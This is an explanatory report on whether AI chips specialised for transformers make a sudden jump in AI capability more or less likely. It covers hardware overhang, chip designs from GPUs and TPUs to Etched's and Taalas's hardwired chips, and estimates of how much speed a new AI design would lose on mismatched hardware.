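# Whether Specialised AI Chips Make a Sudden Jump in AI Capability More or Less Likely

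## The question and the ideas needed to follow it

AI chips are processors used to train and run artificial intelligence systems. AI developers first adopted graphics processors, which were designed to draw images but also suited the arithmetic that AI requires. Chipmakers now increasingly design their products around the transformer, the type of AI system behind ChatGPT, Claude and most other mainstream models. Some AI companies have also begun to design their own chips. TechTarget's *Qualcomm, OpenAI, IBM target AI infrastructure efficiency* reported that OpenAI and the chip company Broadcom announced Jalapeño, a chip for running trained models, in June 2026.

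People who study the pace of AI progress disagree about whether this specialisation makes a sudden jump in AI capability more or less likely. Most of the disagreement is about one case. Suppose all AI chips have been designed with transformers in mind, and a laboratory then finds a far more capable way for machines to learn that has little in common with the transformer.

For the first month, the laboratory has only the chips it already owns or can rent. If the new method runs tolerably on them, thousands of copies could be at work within weeks. If it runs a hundred times slower than it would on suitable chips, the laboratory may have little more than a remarkable demonstration. Over a year, programmers can rewrite the software to use the hardware more efficiently, and the laboratory can buy whatever better-suited chips are on sale. Over five years, chipmakers may well design a suitable chip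 and produce it in quantity, which would remove the mismatch. Jalapeño gives a rough idea of the delays. The analyst Patrick Moorhead told TechTarget to expect the first deployments by the end of 2026 and wide availability only in 2028. Jalapeño serves a kind of model that engineers already understand, so a chip for a new method might take longer.

### Models, computation and chips

A model is a large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training sets the weights from data, and inference runs the finished model, for instance to answer a question. The design of an AI system is the structure of its model and the way it learns. Today's dominant design is the transformer, which processes every word of an input at the same time. It can therefore use the neighbouring words to determine whether "bark" relates to dogs or trees,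 an example from Live Science's *New kind of AI uses a fresh approach to reasoning*. It then predicts its reply one word at a time.

People are also building and testing designs outside the transformer family. One example is BDH-CQ, a small "post-transformer" model from the company Pathway. According to Live Science, it solved almost 30% of the puzzles in ARC-AGI-1, a reasoning test from 2019, and a lightweight OpenAI model did slightly better at about eleven times the cost. Many models score far higher, so BDH-CQ is nothing like the discovery in the example above.

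Training and inference both consist almost entirely of arithmetic, usually measured in floating-point operations, or FLOPs. A FLOP is a single calculation, such as an addition or multiplication, on two numbers in the format that computers use for fractions. FLOPs measure the amount of work, while a machine's speed is measured in FLOPs per second. Lennart Heim's *Transformative AI and Compute* (2021) estimates that OpenAI's language model GPT-3 took more than 3 × 10^23 operations to train, which would occupy a machine sustaining 10^15 operations per second for roughly ten years. "Compute" is the common shorthand for this kind of computation and for the hardware that supplies it.

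A chip holds arithmetic units, memory and the connections between them. Its sustained speed is nearly always lower than the rated speed on its specification sheet, because the rating assumes that the arithmetic units never wait for data, and in practice they usually do. Heim describes a forecasting model by the researcher Ajeya Cotra that assumes a training run gets about a third of the rated speed. How well a chip suits a design depends largely on how large that fraction is.

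Chips also differ in how many kinds of work they can do. A CPU, the main processor of an ordinary computer, runs any program tolerably well. A GPU, or graphics processor, has thousands of arithmetic units that work in parallel, and it is still programmable. An application-specific integrated circuit (ASIC) does one narrow class of work very efficiently. Heim places them on a scale from flexible ("general-purpose") to efficient ("specialised"). Most AI chips are in between.

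### What counts as a sudden jump, and how one could happen

A sudden capability jump is progress far above the previous trend within weeks or months, whatever the cause. AI already improves quickly, so a model that beats its predecessor by the usual margin is not a jump, even if it does something no machine had done before.

One possible cause of a sudden jump is a new AI design. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes expects this, and argues for an unusually strong version of the view in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025). He takes the human cortex as proof that a far more powerful learning algorithm exists, and guesses that training a human-level system with it would take something like one consumer gaming GPU. He thinks the new design will probably arrive in five to 25 years, though he isn't very confident. He says most people who work on AI safety instead expect today's language models to lead smoothly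 to systems beyond human ability.

Scott Alexander reaches a somewhat earlier date by a cruder method in Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*. He uses Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb on which a wait that has lasted *a* years has an *a*/(*a* + *t*) chance of lasting at least *t* more. The transformer is nine years old, so the rule gives even odds of an equally important advance within nine years and a one-in-four chance within three. It uses no information about AI beyond the date of the last advance, so it is best read as a reason not to assume that a new design is far off. Whenever such a design comes, the hardware question is how well the chips already installed can run it.

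A jump could also come from a very large increase in compute for a design that people already use. Heim, following Cotra, breaks down the compute that counts towards a model's capability into factors that multiply:

effective compute = dollars spent × operations per dollar × algorithmic gain

The last factor, the algorithmic gain, is how much more a developer gets from each operation than in some base year. It normally grows at a steady rate. For one standard image-recognition task, Heim reports, better algorithms halved the necessary computation every 16 months. A developer who suddenly spends much more, or gets much better chips for the same model, raises one of the other factors. A design that doesn't suit the chips it runs on raises the algorithmic gain but lowers the number of useful operations that a dollar buys, so its net effect depends on which change is larger.

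A sudden jump could also come from AI that speeds up AI research. The independent evaluator METR examined Anthropic's internal data between August and October 2026. According to *Anthropic, Others Warn of AI Acceleration* (2026), from the news digest seldon.report, METR estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks 1.9 times as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI-assisted research, and faster growth in compute did not explain it. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders must rely on METR's judgement. A nearly doubled pace is well short of a sudden jump, but it could lead to one if the gains compound, with better AI systems doing the research that produces still better ones. METR identified no bottleneck that would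 prevent this.

This last process needs chips both for the AI researchers, which run on inference, and for the experiments they propose. Hardware specialised for transformers helps with both as long as the researchers are studying other transformers. If they discover something other than a transformer, they face the same mismatch as the laboratory in the example.

### Hardware overhang

Much of the debate depends on the idea of a hardware overhang. AI Impacts, an AI forecasting research group, defines this as a situation in which enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems already exists when someone develops the software. A great many such systems would then probably exist as soon as the first one does. If the software instead comes before the hardware is cheap, the first powerful system is very expensive and such systems stay rare.

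A company with a million chips can run 10,000 copies of the new system on the first day if each copy needs a hundred chips, but only one copy if that copy needs all million chips.

An overhang does not require idle chips. Training a model can take far more computation than running it, and *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, a page on the website If Anyone Builds It, points out that the end of training frees the same hardware to run large numbers of copies. But the definition does require that people can divert the hardware to the new system, so a building full of chips is an overhang only for designs that those chips can run. If the chips in the arithmetic above did a tenth of the useful work that suitable chips would do, the company would still have an overhang, but a much smaller one, equivalent to 1,000 copies instead of 10,000.

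### Date, size and speed

Whether specialised chips make a jump "more or less likely" is several questions, and people on both sides switch between them. Specialisation could change the date at which a jump begins, its size (how much progress it contains), or its speed (how quickly that progress arrives once the jump has begun).

Suppose a new system appears in January 2035, and within two months AI makes as much progress as it would have made in six years on the old trend. The date of the jump is January 2035, its size is six years' worth of progress, and its speed is 36 times the trend. If the same progress took three years, the speed would be twice the trend, about what METR measured at Anthropic. The date and size would be the same, but governments and other companies would experience something quite different.

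Specialisation plausibly affects the date, size and speed of a jump, each by a separate mechanism. It may move the date because researchers tend to work on what the available machines can run. An article on the blog of SIGARCH, a professional society for computer architects, argues that research that fits a cloud company's idle chips is more likely to get done than an idea that needs a new kind of chip. The size of the jump depends partly on how much usable hardware is available when the discovery comes. Its speed depends on how long the discoverers need to get enough suitable chips, if they do not already have them.

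A change that looks reassuring on one of these counts can be alarming on another. Anders Sandberg's *Why early singularities are softer* (2010) summarises an early argument for this, from a talk he gave with Carl Shulman. If hardware limits AI, the first human-level system will use nearly all the computing power its makers can afford. That leaves little for extra copies, and further growth can be only as fast as growth in the supply of hardware. If software limits AI, hardware keeps improving while researchers search for the missing ideas, so by the time they build the first human-level system, there is far more computing power than it needs. The transition should therefore be gradual if it comes early and sharp if it comes late. Sandberg thought it hard to argue coherently for a transition that is both late and gradual.

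Sandberg and Shulman's argument treats computing power as a single quantity that any software can use. That was a reasonable simplification in 2010, but it may fail with specialised chips. If it does, a late transition could still be fairly smooth, because the abundant hardware would be poorly suited to the new AI design. But if specialisation only delays the discovery of that design, and the chips turn out to run it well enough, the argument applies in full and the delay makes the jump bigger.

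In 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, used this link between date and speed to argue for building advanced AI soon, before a large overhang could accumulate. *If Anyone Builds It* rejects this argument, partly because intelligence may have thresholds past which progress is fast, however scarce chips were at the start. It adds that Altman later rushed to build far more hardware.

### The main answers

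On the most reassuring view, chips built for transformers would run a very different AI design so badly that its discoverers could do little with it at first. They would have to wait for new chips, and the system could spread only as fast as factories made them. This would give everyone else some time to notice and respond.

Others reply that AI chips are flexible enough to run a new design, or that the design would need so little computation that waste would hardly matter. If Byrnes is right that a single gaming GPU would be enough, a data centre could lose most of its capacity because its chips suited the design poorly and still run an enormous number of copies. Alexander observes that most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT went into scaling up, which the laboratories have now done.

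Alexander expects laboratories to adopt a new design only when the old one stops improving, and progress to then continue at about the same rate, so he does not himself forecast a jump.

Some people accept that the mismatch is real but don't find it reassuring. They think specialisation keeps researchers working on transformers, which delays a better design until the world has many more chips and chip factories. The mismatch would then protect against a sudden jump only temporarily, and would make the eventual jump larger.

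In *Hardware Hedging Scaling Risks*, the essayist Gwern Branwen considers a possible training method whose steps must run in strict order, so extra GPUs would not help and most of a giant data centre would sit idle. Whoever owned chips that were fast at such serial work could make the jump and reach the market years before everyone else. Gwern gives this a probability below 25%.

A sudden jump might also happen without a new AI architecture. Heim wrote in 2021 that hardware made for one specific AI architecture could bring orders of magnitude of progress. If such gains came all at once, or sped up AI-assisted research enough, specialised chips could cause a jump in the capability of existing transformers.

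## What makes a chip specialised, and what each kind can run

Designers make a chip more efficient mainly by leaving out things such as circuits for handling unexpected work, precision the work doesn't need, and routes its data will never take. What they leave out determines which AI designs the chip can run.

### Where the efficiency comes from

To multiply two numbers, a general-purpose processor fetches an instruction, works out what it means, finds the numbers, multiplies them and stores the answer. The multiplication is the cheap part. These are typical energy costs, estimated in 2016, in picojoules (trillionths of a joule):

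| Step | Energy (picojoules) |
|---|---|
| Multiply two 16-bit numbers | 1.1 |
| Multiply two 32-bit numbers | 3.7 |
| Read a register, a tiny store beside the arithmetic units | 6 |
| Read the nearest cache, a small memory on the chip | 10 |
| Direct one instruction through a fast CPU core | 20–40 |
| Read the main memory, on separate chips | 1,300–2,600 |

A processor that does a single 16-bit multiplication per instruction spends 18 to 36 times as much energy on handling the instruction as on the multiplication itself. Specialised chips reduce this overhead by doing many operations per instruction. In a tensor processing unit (TPU), the AI chip that Google has made since 2015, one instruction can start many thousands of multiplications, so the chip needs little control circuitry. Control takes up 2% of the silicon in the second TPU and arithmetic takes up 39%, compared with 30% and 21%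 in a core of Intel's Skylake CPU. Only work that repeats the same operation on a great many numbers can benefit. A program that often has to choose between different next steps would leave most of a TPU's multipliers idle.

Moving data can use far more energy than control. One read from main memory takes over a thousand times the energy of a 16-bit multiplication, so designers try to use each number many times once the chip has fetched it. Matrix multiplication is ideal for such reuse. A matrix is a grid of numbers, and multiplying two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices takes a billion multiplications but only two million input numbers, so each number is used in 1,000 multiplications. If the chip fetches every number only once, memory reads use about 3 to 5 picojoules per multiplication, compared with 2,600 to 5,200 if it fetches both numbers afresh each time.

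TPUs get this reuse from a systolic array, a grid of multipliers that pass numbers directly to their neighbours instead of sending them back to memory. The chip still needs a lot of memory to keep the array supplied with numbers, and memory takes up 44% of the second TPU, more than arithmetic does.

Lower precision saves energy too. A 16-bit multiplication uses less than a third of the energy of a 32-bit one, and 16-bit numbers need half the memory and half the data transfer. Today's models tolerate rounding well enough that many AI chips work with 8-bit or even 4-bit numbers. A learning method that depended on very small differences between numbers would benefit little from these low-precision circuits.

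Designers can also fix the paths that data takes. A flexible chip needs switches so that its arithmetic units can receive data from many parts of memory. If the designer knows the route in advance, fixed wires can replace the switches. Wafer's *breaking down Etched's Sohu*, a newsletter analysis of patents from the chip startup Etched, describes a layout in which each memory chip connects permanently to particular columns of a systolic array. The most extreme version stores a model's weights inside the circuits that multiply by them, so the chip never fetches them.

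### From chips that run anything to chips that run one model

Chipmakers use these savings to very different degrees.

| Chip | Fixed in hardware | Left to software | Can it train? | What it cannot run, or runs badly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPU | Very little | Any program | Yes, slowly | Runs every design, but too slowly for large models |
| GPU (Nvidia, AMD) | Thousands of parallel arithmetic units, some only for matrices | Any program, ideally a parallel one | Yes | Runs work badly if each step must wait for the last |
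| TPU (Google), Trainium (Amazon) | Large matrix units, with much slower units for other arithmetic | The model's structure and weights | Yes | Runs designs with little matrix multiplication badly |
| On-chip-memory chips (Cerebras, Groq) | A fast but small memory on the processor itself | The model's structure and weights | Cerebras yes, Groq no | Needs several chips for a large model |
| Etched's Sohu, as announced in 2024 | The sequence of operations in a transformer | The transformer's size, details and weights | No | Cannot run anything except transformers |
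| Etched's 2026 system | Matrix circuits that run at low voltage | Any model structure, according to Etched | Sold for inference only | Undisclosed |
| Taalas's HC1 | The structure and weights of one model | Length of input, small add-on weights | No | Cannot run any other model |

Training requires more of a chip than inference does. The chip has to keep the intermediate results of each calculation, work backwards through them to find how every weight should change, and write the new weights, usually at higher precision. An inference chip can omit support for these steps. People who discovered a new AI design would therefore have to train their first model on other hardware, even if inference chips later ran it well.

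GPUs remain the most flexible of the common AI chips. They keep a model's weights in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips placed beside the processor, and load them into programmable arithmetic units. According to Lilly (2026), in *AMD Buys Startup Taalas To Bake AI Models Straight Into Silicon*, this lets a single server run thousands of different models, but it uses a lot of power and requires heavy memory traffic. Modern GPUs are still partly specialised. Nvidia's H100 has 528 "tensor cores", which only multiply small matrices, and a program that cannot use them gets only a fraction of the chip's rated speed.

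TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips devote even more of their computing capacity to matrix multiplication. According to Wafer, the matrix unit in NeuronCore-v2, the processing core of the first Trainium, performs 90 trillion operations per second. The vector unit, which handles most other arithmetic, performs 2.3 trillion. An AI design that used no matrix multiplication would still run on this chip, but at about a fortieth of its advertised speed.

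Google's chips also now depend more on reuse. To keep the second TPU fully busy, a program had to perform about 77 operations for every byte it fetched from HBM. The seventh requires about 312, because Google has increased the chips' arithmetic speed fiftyfold but their memory speed only twelvefold. A new design that used each number only a few times would therefore waste more of a TPU's arithmetic capacity today than it would have in 2017.

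Cerebras and Groq make chips that keep weights in SRAM, memory on the processor itself that is much faster than HBM but takes up far more space per bit. Cerebras makes a single chip the size of a whole silicon wafer, with 44 gigabytes of SRAM. AI Central's *Hardwired* notes that the chip can run any model that fits and can also train models. A 70-billion-parameter model with 16-bit weights takes 140 gigabytes, so it would need at least four wafers. Groq's chips are for inference. According to SiliconANGLE's *AMD acquires Taalas to hardwire AI models into silicon* (2026), Nvidia licensed Groq's technology in December 2025, reportedly for $20 billion, and unveiled a chip based on it in March 2026.

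These chips are specialised for fast access to data rather than for any one kind of model. They might therefore suit an unfamiliar design better than a GPU would, especially if the design uses each number only once or twice.

### Etched

Three Harvard dropouts started Etched in 2022 on a much narrower bet, that transformers would take over AI. In June 2024 Etched announced Sohu, a chip with the transformer's structure built into its circuits. By Etched's figures, a server with eight Sohus could produce more than 500,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) per second running Meta's Llama 70B model, and could replace 160 H100s, or 20 per Sohu.

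In exchange, Sohu could run almost nothing else. Etched said it could not run convolutional networks (CNNs), long the standard design for images, or recurrent networks (RNNs) such as the common LSTM, which read a sequence one step at a time and carry a memory forward. Etched also ruled out the recommendation models behind Instagram's advertisements and AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's protein-structure model, even though AlphaFold 2 relies heavily on attention, the transformer's central operation. If state-space models or any other new architecture replaced transformers, Etched wrote, "our chips will be useless."

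According to the startup newsletter Why You Should Join, customers could still vary a transformer's size, the kind of data it handled, its attention mechanism, its masking (which words may influence which others) and its activation function (a simple formula applied between the matrix multiplications).

Etched argued that GPUs use most of their silicon to make them programmable. It calculated that the H100's matrix circuits contain about 2.7 billion of the chip's 80 billion transistors, or 3.3%. Wafer accepts the arithmetic but thinks the comparison is misleading, because most of the other transistors are in caches, registers and memory connections, which a transformer chip also needs. It estimates that a designer could remove only 10% to 15% of the chip. Because the matrix circuits take up so little of the chip, that would still make room for two or three times as many.

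Wafer estimates that keeping the multipliers busy accounts for a further factor of about three in the claimed twentyfold gain. GPUs use 30% to 40% of their matrix capacity during typical inference, and Etched claimed over 90% for Sohu. Another factor of about two comes from the layout in the patents, which has separate circuits, each with its own memory, for the two main parts of a transformer, so Sohu could work on both at once. One circuit handles attention, in which the model compares words with the words before them. The other handles the feed-forward step, which passes the result through two large matrix multiplications. Multiplied by the earlier factor, these two give a gain of about 18 times.

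The advantage also depends on how many users the chip serves at a time. It can fetch the model's weights from memory once for a large batch of requests, but with a single request, fetching them takes up most of the time. Wafer estimates that Sohu's memory was only about 1.4 times as fast as the H100's, so Sohu would have served a single user about 1.4 times as fast as that GPU.

Only the last of Wafer's three factors, the factor of two, clearly requires a transformer. Other models built on matrix multiplication could also benefit from the first two, less control logic and busier multipliers. If Wafer's estimates are roughly right, Etched's 2024 argument overstated how much the company would lose by making its chip more flexible.

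It has since done so. On 30 June 2026 Etched announced a working chip and systems that ran the transformers DeepSeek, Qwen and Llama, as well as Mamba, a state-space model. A state-space model keeps a fixed-size summary of everything it has read and updates it with each new word, whereas a transformer keeps a record of every earlier word and consults it each time. In 2024, state-space models would have made the company's chips useless. In July Etched called its hardware "architecture-agnostic" and said that customers would not have to bet on a single model design.

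*Frontier Inference Clusters* (2026) describes some of Etched's new hardware. The multiplying circuits run at less than half the voltage of most AI chips. The energy a circuit uses each time it switches rises with the square of the voltage, so halving the voltage cuts that energy to about a quarter. The chip then produces less heat and can keep more multipliers running without slowing down. Etched says it sustains over 80% of its rated speed on very large models. The circuits form "splittable" arrays, which presumably divide into smaller ones when a model's matrices are small. A pool of SRAM shared across many chips is used alongside HBM to reduce the wait for data.

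None of this depends on the transformer. In 2024 Etched blamed the GPU's low efficiency on programmability, and in 2026 it blamed heat and slow memory. HedgeCo.Net's *Jane Street Leads Etched's $700 Million Round at a $21 Billion Mark* (2026), drawing on a TechCrunch interview with co-founder Robert Wachen, reported that Etched no longer builds a model into the silicon. Kleiner Perkins, an investor in the company, says the founders expanded their thesis from transformers to inference in general as the market evolved. That is a commercial reason for the change, and Etched has not published a technical one. Etched did not use the name Sohu in its June announcements, so it is unclear whether it revised that chip or replaced it.

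Mamba is also a fairly easy test of flexibility. Its first version relied on an operation called a scan, which could not keep a GPU's matrix units busy. According to Wafer, the developers rebuilt the core of Mamba-2 around matrix multiplication for this reason. Etched hasn't said which version it runs. Running Mamba-2 would show that a chip can handle a different arrangement of matrix multiplications, but not that it can run any conceivable model. Deutscher (2026), in *Inference chip startup Etched raises $700M more at $21B valuation*, presumes that Etched's circuits are still optimised for matrix multiplication and for the dot product, the sum of products used to calculate each entry in the resulting matrix.

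Etched hasn't published how fast Mamba runs on its chip, so outsiders cannot tell how well the chip suits Mamba. The company also hasn't said whether customers can program their own operations or whether the chip could train a model.

Etched delivered its first rack to the trading firm Jane Street in July 2026. The company says this took three years and expects to deliver the next much faster, with three generations of hardware in development at once.

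### Taalas

The Toronto company Taalas designs a separate chip for each model, an approach its founder Ljubisa Bajic calls "total specialization" in *The path to ubiquitous AI*. Its first product, HC1, contains Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, a small transformer with eight billion weights. Taalas writes the weights into memory on the chip that cannot be altered after manufacture. According to AI Central, a single transistor can store four bits of a weight and perform the multiplication that uses it. The chip needs no HBM or liquid cooling because it does not have to move the weights.

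HC1 produces about 17,000 tokens per second for one user, enough to write a 500-word answer in about 0.04 seconds. AI Central puts Cerebras, the previous leader, at roughly 1,900 tokens per second on the same model. Bajic says HC1 costs a twentieth as much to build as competing hardware and uses a tenth of the power. A team of 24 people developed it for about $30 million.

Customers can still change how much text the model processes at once, and they can load low-rank adapters (LoRAs), small sets of extra weights that modify the model's behaviour. The adapters sit in ordinary SRAM on the chip. An adapter might tune Llama to an insurance company's vocabulary, but it cannot turn Llama into a different model. To fit everything on one chip, Taalas stored the weights in 3-bit and 6-bit form, which Bajic concedes made the answers somewhat worse than on a GPU. A second platform, HC2, will use standard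 4-bit numbers.

A customer who wants a new model must buy new chips. Taalas tries to produce them quickly. Factories make a chip's transistors first and then add layers of metal wiring, using a separate pattern for each layer. In Taalas's chips, only two of the 100 or more layers differ from one model to the next, so the company can reuse nearly all of the design. Bajic says the company can turn a model it has never seen into hardware in two months.

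Sources differ on what those two months cover. AI Central says that Taalas can begin shipping finished cards by the end of them. SiliconANGLE applies the figure to tape-out, the point at which a company sends its finished design to the factory. Manufacturing would then take extra time, but the whole process would still be quick compared with the three years that Etched needed for its first rack.

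The two-month figure probably doesn't apply to a radically new AI design. Changing two layers of wiring can give the chip different weights, but the transistors underneath stay the same, and Taalas arranged them for the operations that current language models use. Bajic says the process works for any AI model, but the products he describes are all language models. If a new design needed operations that the existing transistors couldn't perform, Taalas would have to design a new base chip, which would take much longer.

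Model size is another limit. SiliconANGLE reports that HC2 is meant for models of about 20 billion parameters. A trillion-parameter model would need around 50 such chips, each wired with a different part of the model and so needing its own pair of custom layers. Taalas has simulated DeepSeek R1, a model with 671 billion parameters, running across many chips, and Kaitchup's *Taalas HC1* gives the simulated speed as about 12,000 tokens per second per user.

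Companies that run one model for a long time lose little from this rigidity. AI Central argues that many companies do this because they have built products around a particular version and tested it thoroughly. But installed HC1s add nothing to a hardware overhang, because no future model could run on them, whether it was a much better transformer or a new design.

AMD, the second-largest maker of GPUs for AI, agreed in August 2026 to buy Taalas. The German report *AMD-Aktie* (2026) says the purchase closed on 17 November and that AMD has given no date for a first product. AMD plans to combine Taalas's fixed-chip technology with its Instinct GPUs in larger systems. According to Asianet Newsable's *AMD Buys Toronto AI Chip Startup Taalas*, AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, said in July that GPUs would remain the majority of the AI chip market because they can support newly developed models.

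### Specialised for matrices or for transformers

AI chips can be specialised in two ways, with very different consequences for a new model design. Nearly all are built for dense matrix arithmetic, which means multiplying large grids of numbers with few zeros to skip, but very few are built specifically for the transformer.

Google was using its first TPU in 2015, two years before the transformer was published. Google built the chip around a systolic array designed for the neural networks of the time, including convolutional and recurrent ones. The latest TPU still has a systolic array at its core, and transformers do well on it because they also consist largely of matrix multiplications.

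The fit isn't perfect even now. Attention alternates matrix multiplications with softmax, a step that turns raw scores into proportions. On many chips, the systolic array has to wait while the much slower vector unit computes softmax. Wafer describes a modified array from researchers at EPFL, a Swiss university, that does both the multiplications and softmax. During attention, it kept its multipliers 1.77 times as busy as Amazon's NeuronCore-v2 and 4.83 times as busy as Google's TPU v5e. Gaps that large show that neither company's chip was designed closely around the transformer.

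Product names can make a chip sound more specialised than it is. Nvidia's recent GPUs include a "Transformer Engine", but it mainly manages low-precision numbers during matrix multiplication, which could help other kinds of model too.

The 2024 version of Sohu depended on the transformer, and HC1 depends on one particular transformer. More chips of this sort may follow. The Next Web's *Nvidia rival Etched doubles its value to $10.3B in seven months* mentions reports that Google is hardwiring the architecture of its Gemini models into a chip called Frozen v2. If such chips came to make up most of the world's supply, any new model design outside the transformer family would be unusable on most hardware.

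GPUs, TPUs and Trainium can run a model design well if it spends most of its time multiplying large dense matrices, even if it has nothing resembling attention. A design that seldom did so would rely on the slower parts of the chip and lose most of the advertised speed.

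## How much a new design loses on chips built for another

Most AI chips could run a new design at some speed, so the practical question is how much speed it would lose. The mismatch penalty, *m*, is how many times less useful work a design gets from a given chip than it would get from an equally advanced chip built for it:

*m* = speed on a chip built for the design ÷ speed on the existing chip

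If *m* is 1, existing chips run the new design as well as chips built for it would. If *m* is 10, a laboratory with 100,000 existing chips can do only as much as it could with 10,000 built for the design.

Nobody can measure *m* for a design that doesn't exist yet. Even for a known design, the ideal chip usually exists only on paper, so *m* has to be estimated. A design loses speed mostly because it waits for data from memory, because its steps must run one after another, or because nobody has written good software for it yet.

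### Waiting for memory

A chip can work only as fast as its arithmetic units allow, and only as fast as its memory can feed them. Engineers combine these two limits in the roofline model:

attainable speed = min(peak speed, memory bandwidth × operations per byte)

Memory bandwidth is the number of bytes a chip can fetch from its main memory each second. Operations per byte is the number of calculations a design performs for each byte fetched.

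Nvidia says Rubin, its current GPU for data centres, can perform 4,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second (4,000 teraFLOP/s) and fetch 19.2 trillion bytes per second (19.2 TB/s). A design must therefore perform at least 208 operations per byte fetched to reach Rubin's peak. The minimum for the older H100, at about 989 teraFLOP/s and 3.35 TB/s, is about 295.

Now suppose a design performs only two operations per byte read from memory. This happens if the model uses each 8-bit weight, which takes up one byte, only once, multiplying it by one number and adding the result to a running total. Rubin's memory bandwidth of 19.2 terabytes per second then limits it to 2 × 19.2, or about 38 teraFLOP/s.

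| Chip and type of arithmetic | Peak speed (teraFLOP/s) | Operations per byte needed to reach it | Share of peak at 2 operations per byte |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, 16-bit, matrix units | 989 | 295 | 0.68% |
| Rubin, 16-bit, matrix units | 4,000 | 208 | 0.96% |
| Rubin, 8-bit, matrix units | 17,500 | 911 | 0.22% |
| Rubin, 4-bit, matrix units | 35,000 | 1,823 | 0.11% |
| Rubin, 32-bit, ordinary units | 130 | 7 | 30% |

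The last row is for designs that don't multiply matrices. The "peak speed" in the formula has to be that of the circuits a design can use, and these designs would use Rubin's ordinary arithmetic units, which are 31 times slower than its 16-bit matrix units. Memory would be fast enough for such a design, but the slower arithmetic units would limit its speed.

An unusual number format can slow a design down even more. Nvidia's preliminary datasheet for Rubin lists 250 trillion operations per second for 8-bit whole numbers, a seventieth of the speed for 8-bit floating-point numbers. A design that depended on whole-number arithmetic would have compared better with other designs on some older chips.

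These percentages don't give *m* directly, because *m* depends on how fast the design would run on an equally advanced chip built for it. A design running at 1% of Rubin's peak has a mismatch penalty of 100 only if someone could build such a chip that ran it 100 times faster, which would take about 100 times Rubin's memory bandwidth. The Groq-based chip that Nvidia sells alongside Rubin reads its on-chip memory at about 150 TB/s, roughly eight times Rubin's rate, so *m* measured against that chip would be about eight. The penalty would be lower per dollar, because a large model needs so many Groq chips. A chip with even faster memory would raise the estimate.

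The factor of 31 for designs without matrix multiplication is probably an upper limit too. A chipmaker couldn't recover that loss by removing the matrix units, because they contain only 3.3% of the H100's transistors, by Etched's count. The gain would have to come from circuits made for the new design's operations, and its size would depend on how repetitive those operations were.

### Transformers waste capacity too

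Transformers don't use a chip perfectly, so a new design doesn't have to either in order to compete. The usual measure of how fully a model uses a chip is model FLOP utilisation, the share of the chip's rated speed that goes into arithmetic the model requires.

Recent figures for utilisation during training vary widely. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026) puts it at 40% to 70% for frontier models. *EngGPT2* (2026), a report on a smaller model, gives an average of about 21% and a peak of 31% for a 23-day phase of training. Utilisation fell to about 8% in a later phase, partly because of how the developers processed the data.

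Nvidia's own engineers do no better on average. Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale*, found that training jobs on a group of the company's large clusters averaged about 20% over two weeks, although they consider 35% to 50% healthy. Only about a fifth of the workloads reported a figure, and some of those figures were wrong. For one job on 288 GPUs, the software miscounted the operations in an unusual model and reported 54%, while counters inside the chips showed 26%. Self-reported figures near the top of the range may therefore be too high.

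If a transformer gets 20% to 40% of a chip's peak performance and a new design gets 1%, the new design gets 20 to 40 times less than the transformer, though 100 times less than the peak.

The gap can disappear when a model generates text. Techzine's *Why etching LLMs into silicon won't remove the biggest bottleneck* notes that memory bandwidth limits this step in a transformer. With a single user, the transformer performs about two operations per weight, the same as the design in the table. Serving users in large batches raises that number, and would also raise it for a new design whose users can share weights.

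### Steps that must happen in order

AI chips are fast mainly because they do thousands of calculations at the same time. Amdahl's law gives the speed-up from splitting a job among *N* arithmetic units when only a share *p* of the job can be split:

speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*N*)

Suppose a job would take one unit 10,000 hours. If all of it can be split, 10,000 units finish in one hour. If 1% of it has to be done in order, that part takes 100 hours and the whole job takes about 101. Doubling the number of units would then save only about half an hour.

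The extreme case is a learning method that must finish each update to its weights before it starts the next. If it needs a trillion updates and each takes 10 microseconds, training takes about 116 days, whether the laboratory has one GPU or a million. Gwern Branwen's scenario of serial training is an example. Even the best possible chip would have to do the updates in order, so *m* can be small even when most of a data centre is idle. If that chip could do each update in one microsecond, it would finish in about 12 days, and *m* would be 10.

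Real designs are rarely so extreme. The best-studied serial ones are recurrent networks (RNNs), which update their memory, or state, after each word. *Why Are Linear RNNs More Parallelizable?* (2026) writes the update as

*h*ₜ = *f*(*h*ₜ₋₁, *x*ₜ)

where *x*ₜ is the current word, *h*ₜ₋₁ is the state after the previous word and *f* is the rule that combines them. A text of 8,192 words takes 8,192 updates in order. A transformer can process all the words together during training. An RNN still gives a GPU plenty to do, though, because the GPU can read many texts side by side and each update contains a matrix multiplication that it can split.

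Sometimes the steps can also be computed partly in parallel. If *f* is linear, meaning that it only multiplies the state by one term and adds another, two consecutive updates combine into a single update of the same kind. A GPU can combine all the pairs at once, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, covering 8,192 updates in 13 rounds. State-space models such as Mamba use this method.

Older RNNs such as the LSTM are nonlinear, so their updates don't combine this way. *ParaRNN* (Danieli, Rodríguez and colleagues at Apple, 2025) gets round this by guessing every state in the text, checking how far each one is from what the formula requires, and correcting them all together. The correction uses a linear approximation of *f*, so the GPU can combine the steps in pairs. Three rounds of correction were enough for the networks the researchers tested. The method was up to 665 times as fast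 as a simple version that took the steps in order, and they used it to train RNNs with seven billion weights in about the time comparable models need.

Danieli and colleagues had to change the networks, because full matrices inside *f* would have made the corrections take far too much memory and arithmetic. They used diagonal matrices, which stop the different parts of the state from mixing during an update, and left the mixing to later layers. The altered networks still predicted text slightly better than a transformer of the same size, though not as well as Mamba-2.

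It is unclear how far such rewriting can go. *ParaTTT* (2026), which presents another method of this kind, mentions a 2026 design called M²RNN that still has to take its steps in order. It also cites theoretical results that, under certain assumptions, place transformers and some state-space models in a class of highly parallel computations. If that class is as limited as theorists suspect, these models cannot reliably track an arbitrarily long series of rearrangements, such as repeated shuffles of a deck of cards, although a step-by-step network can in principle.

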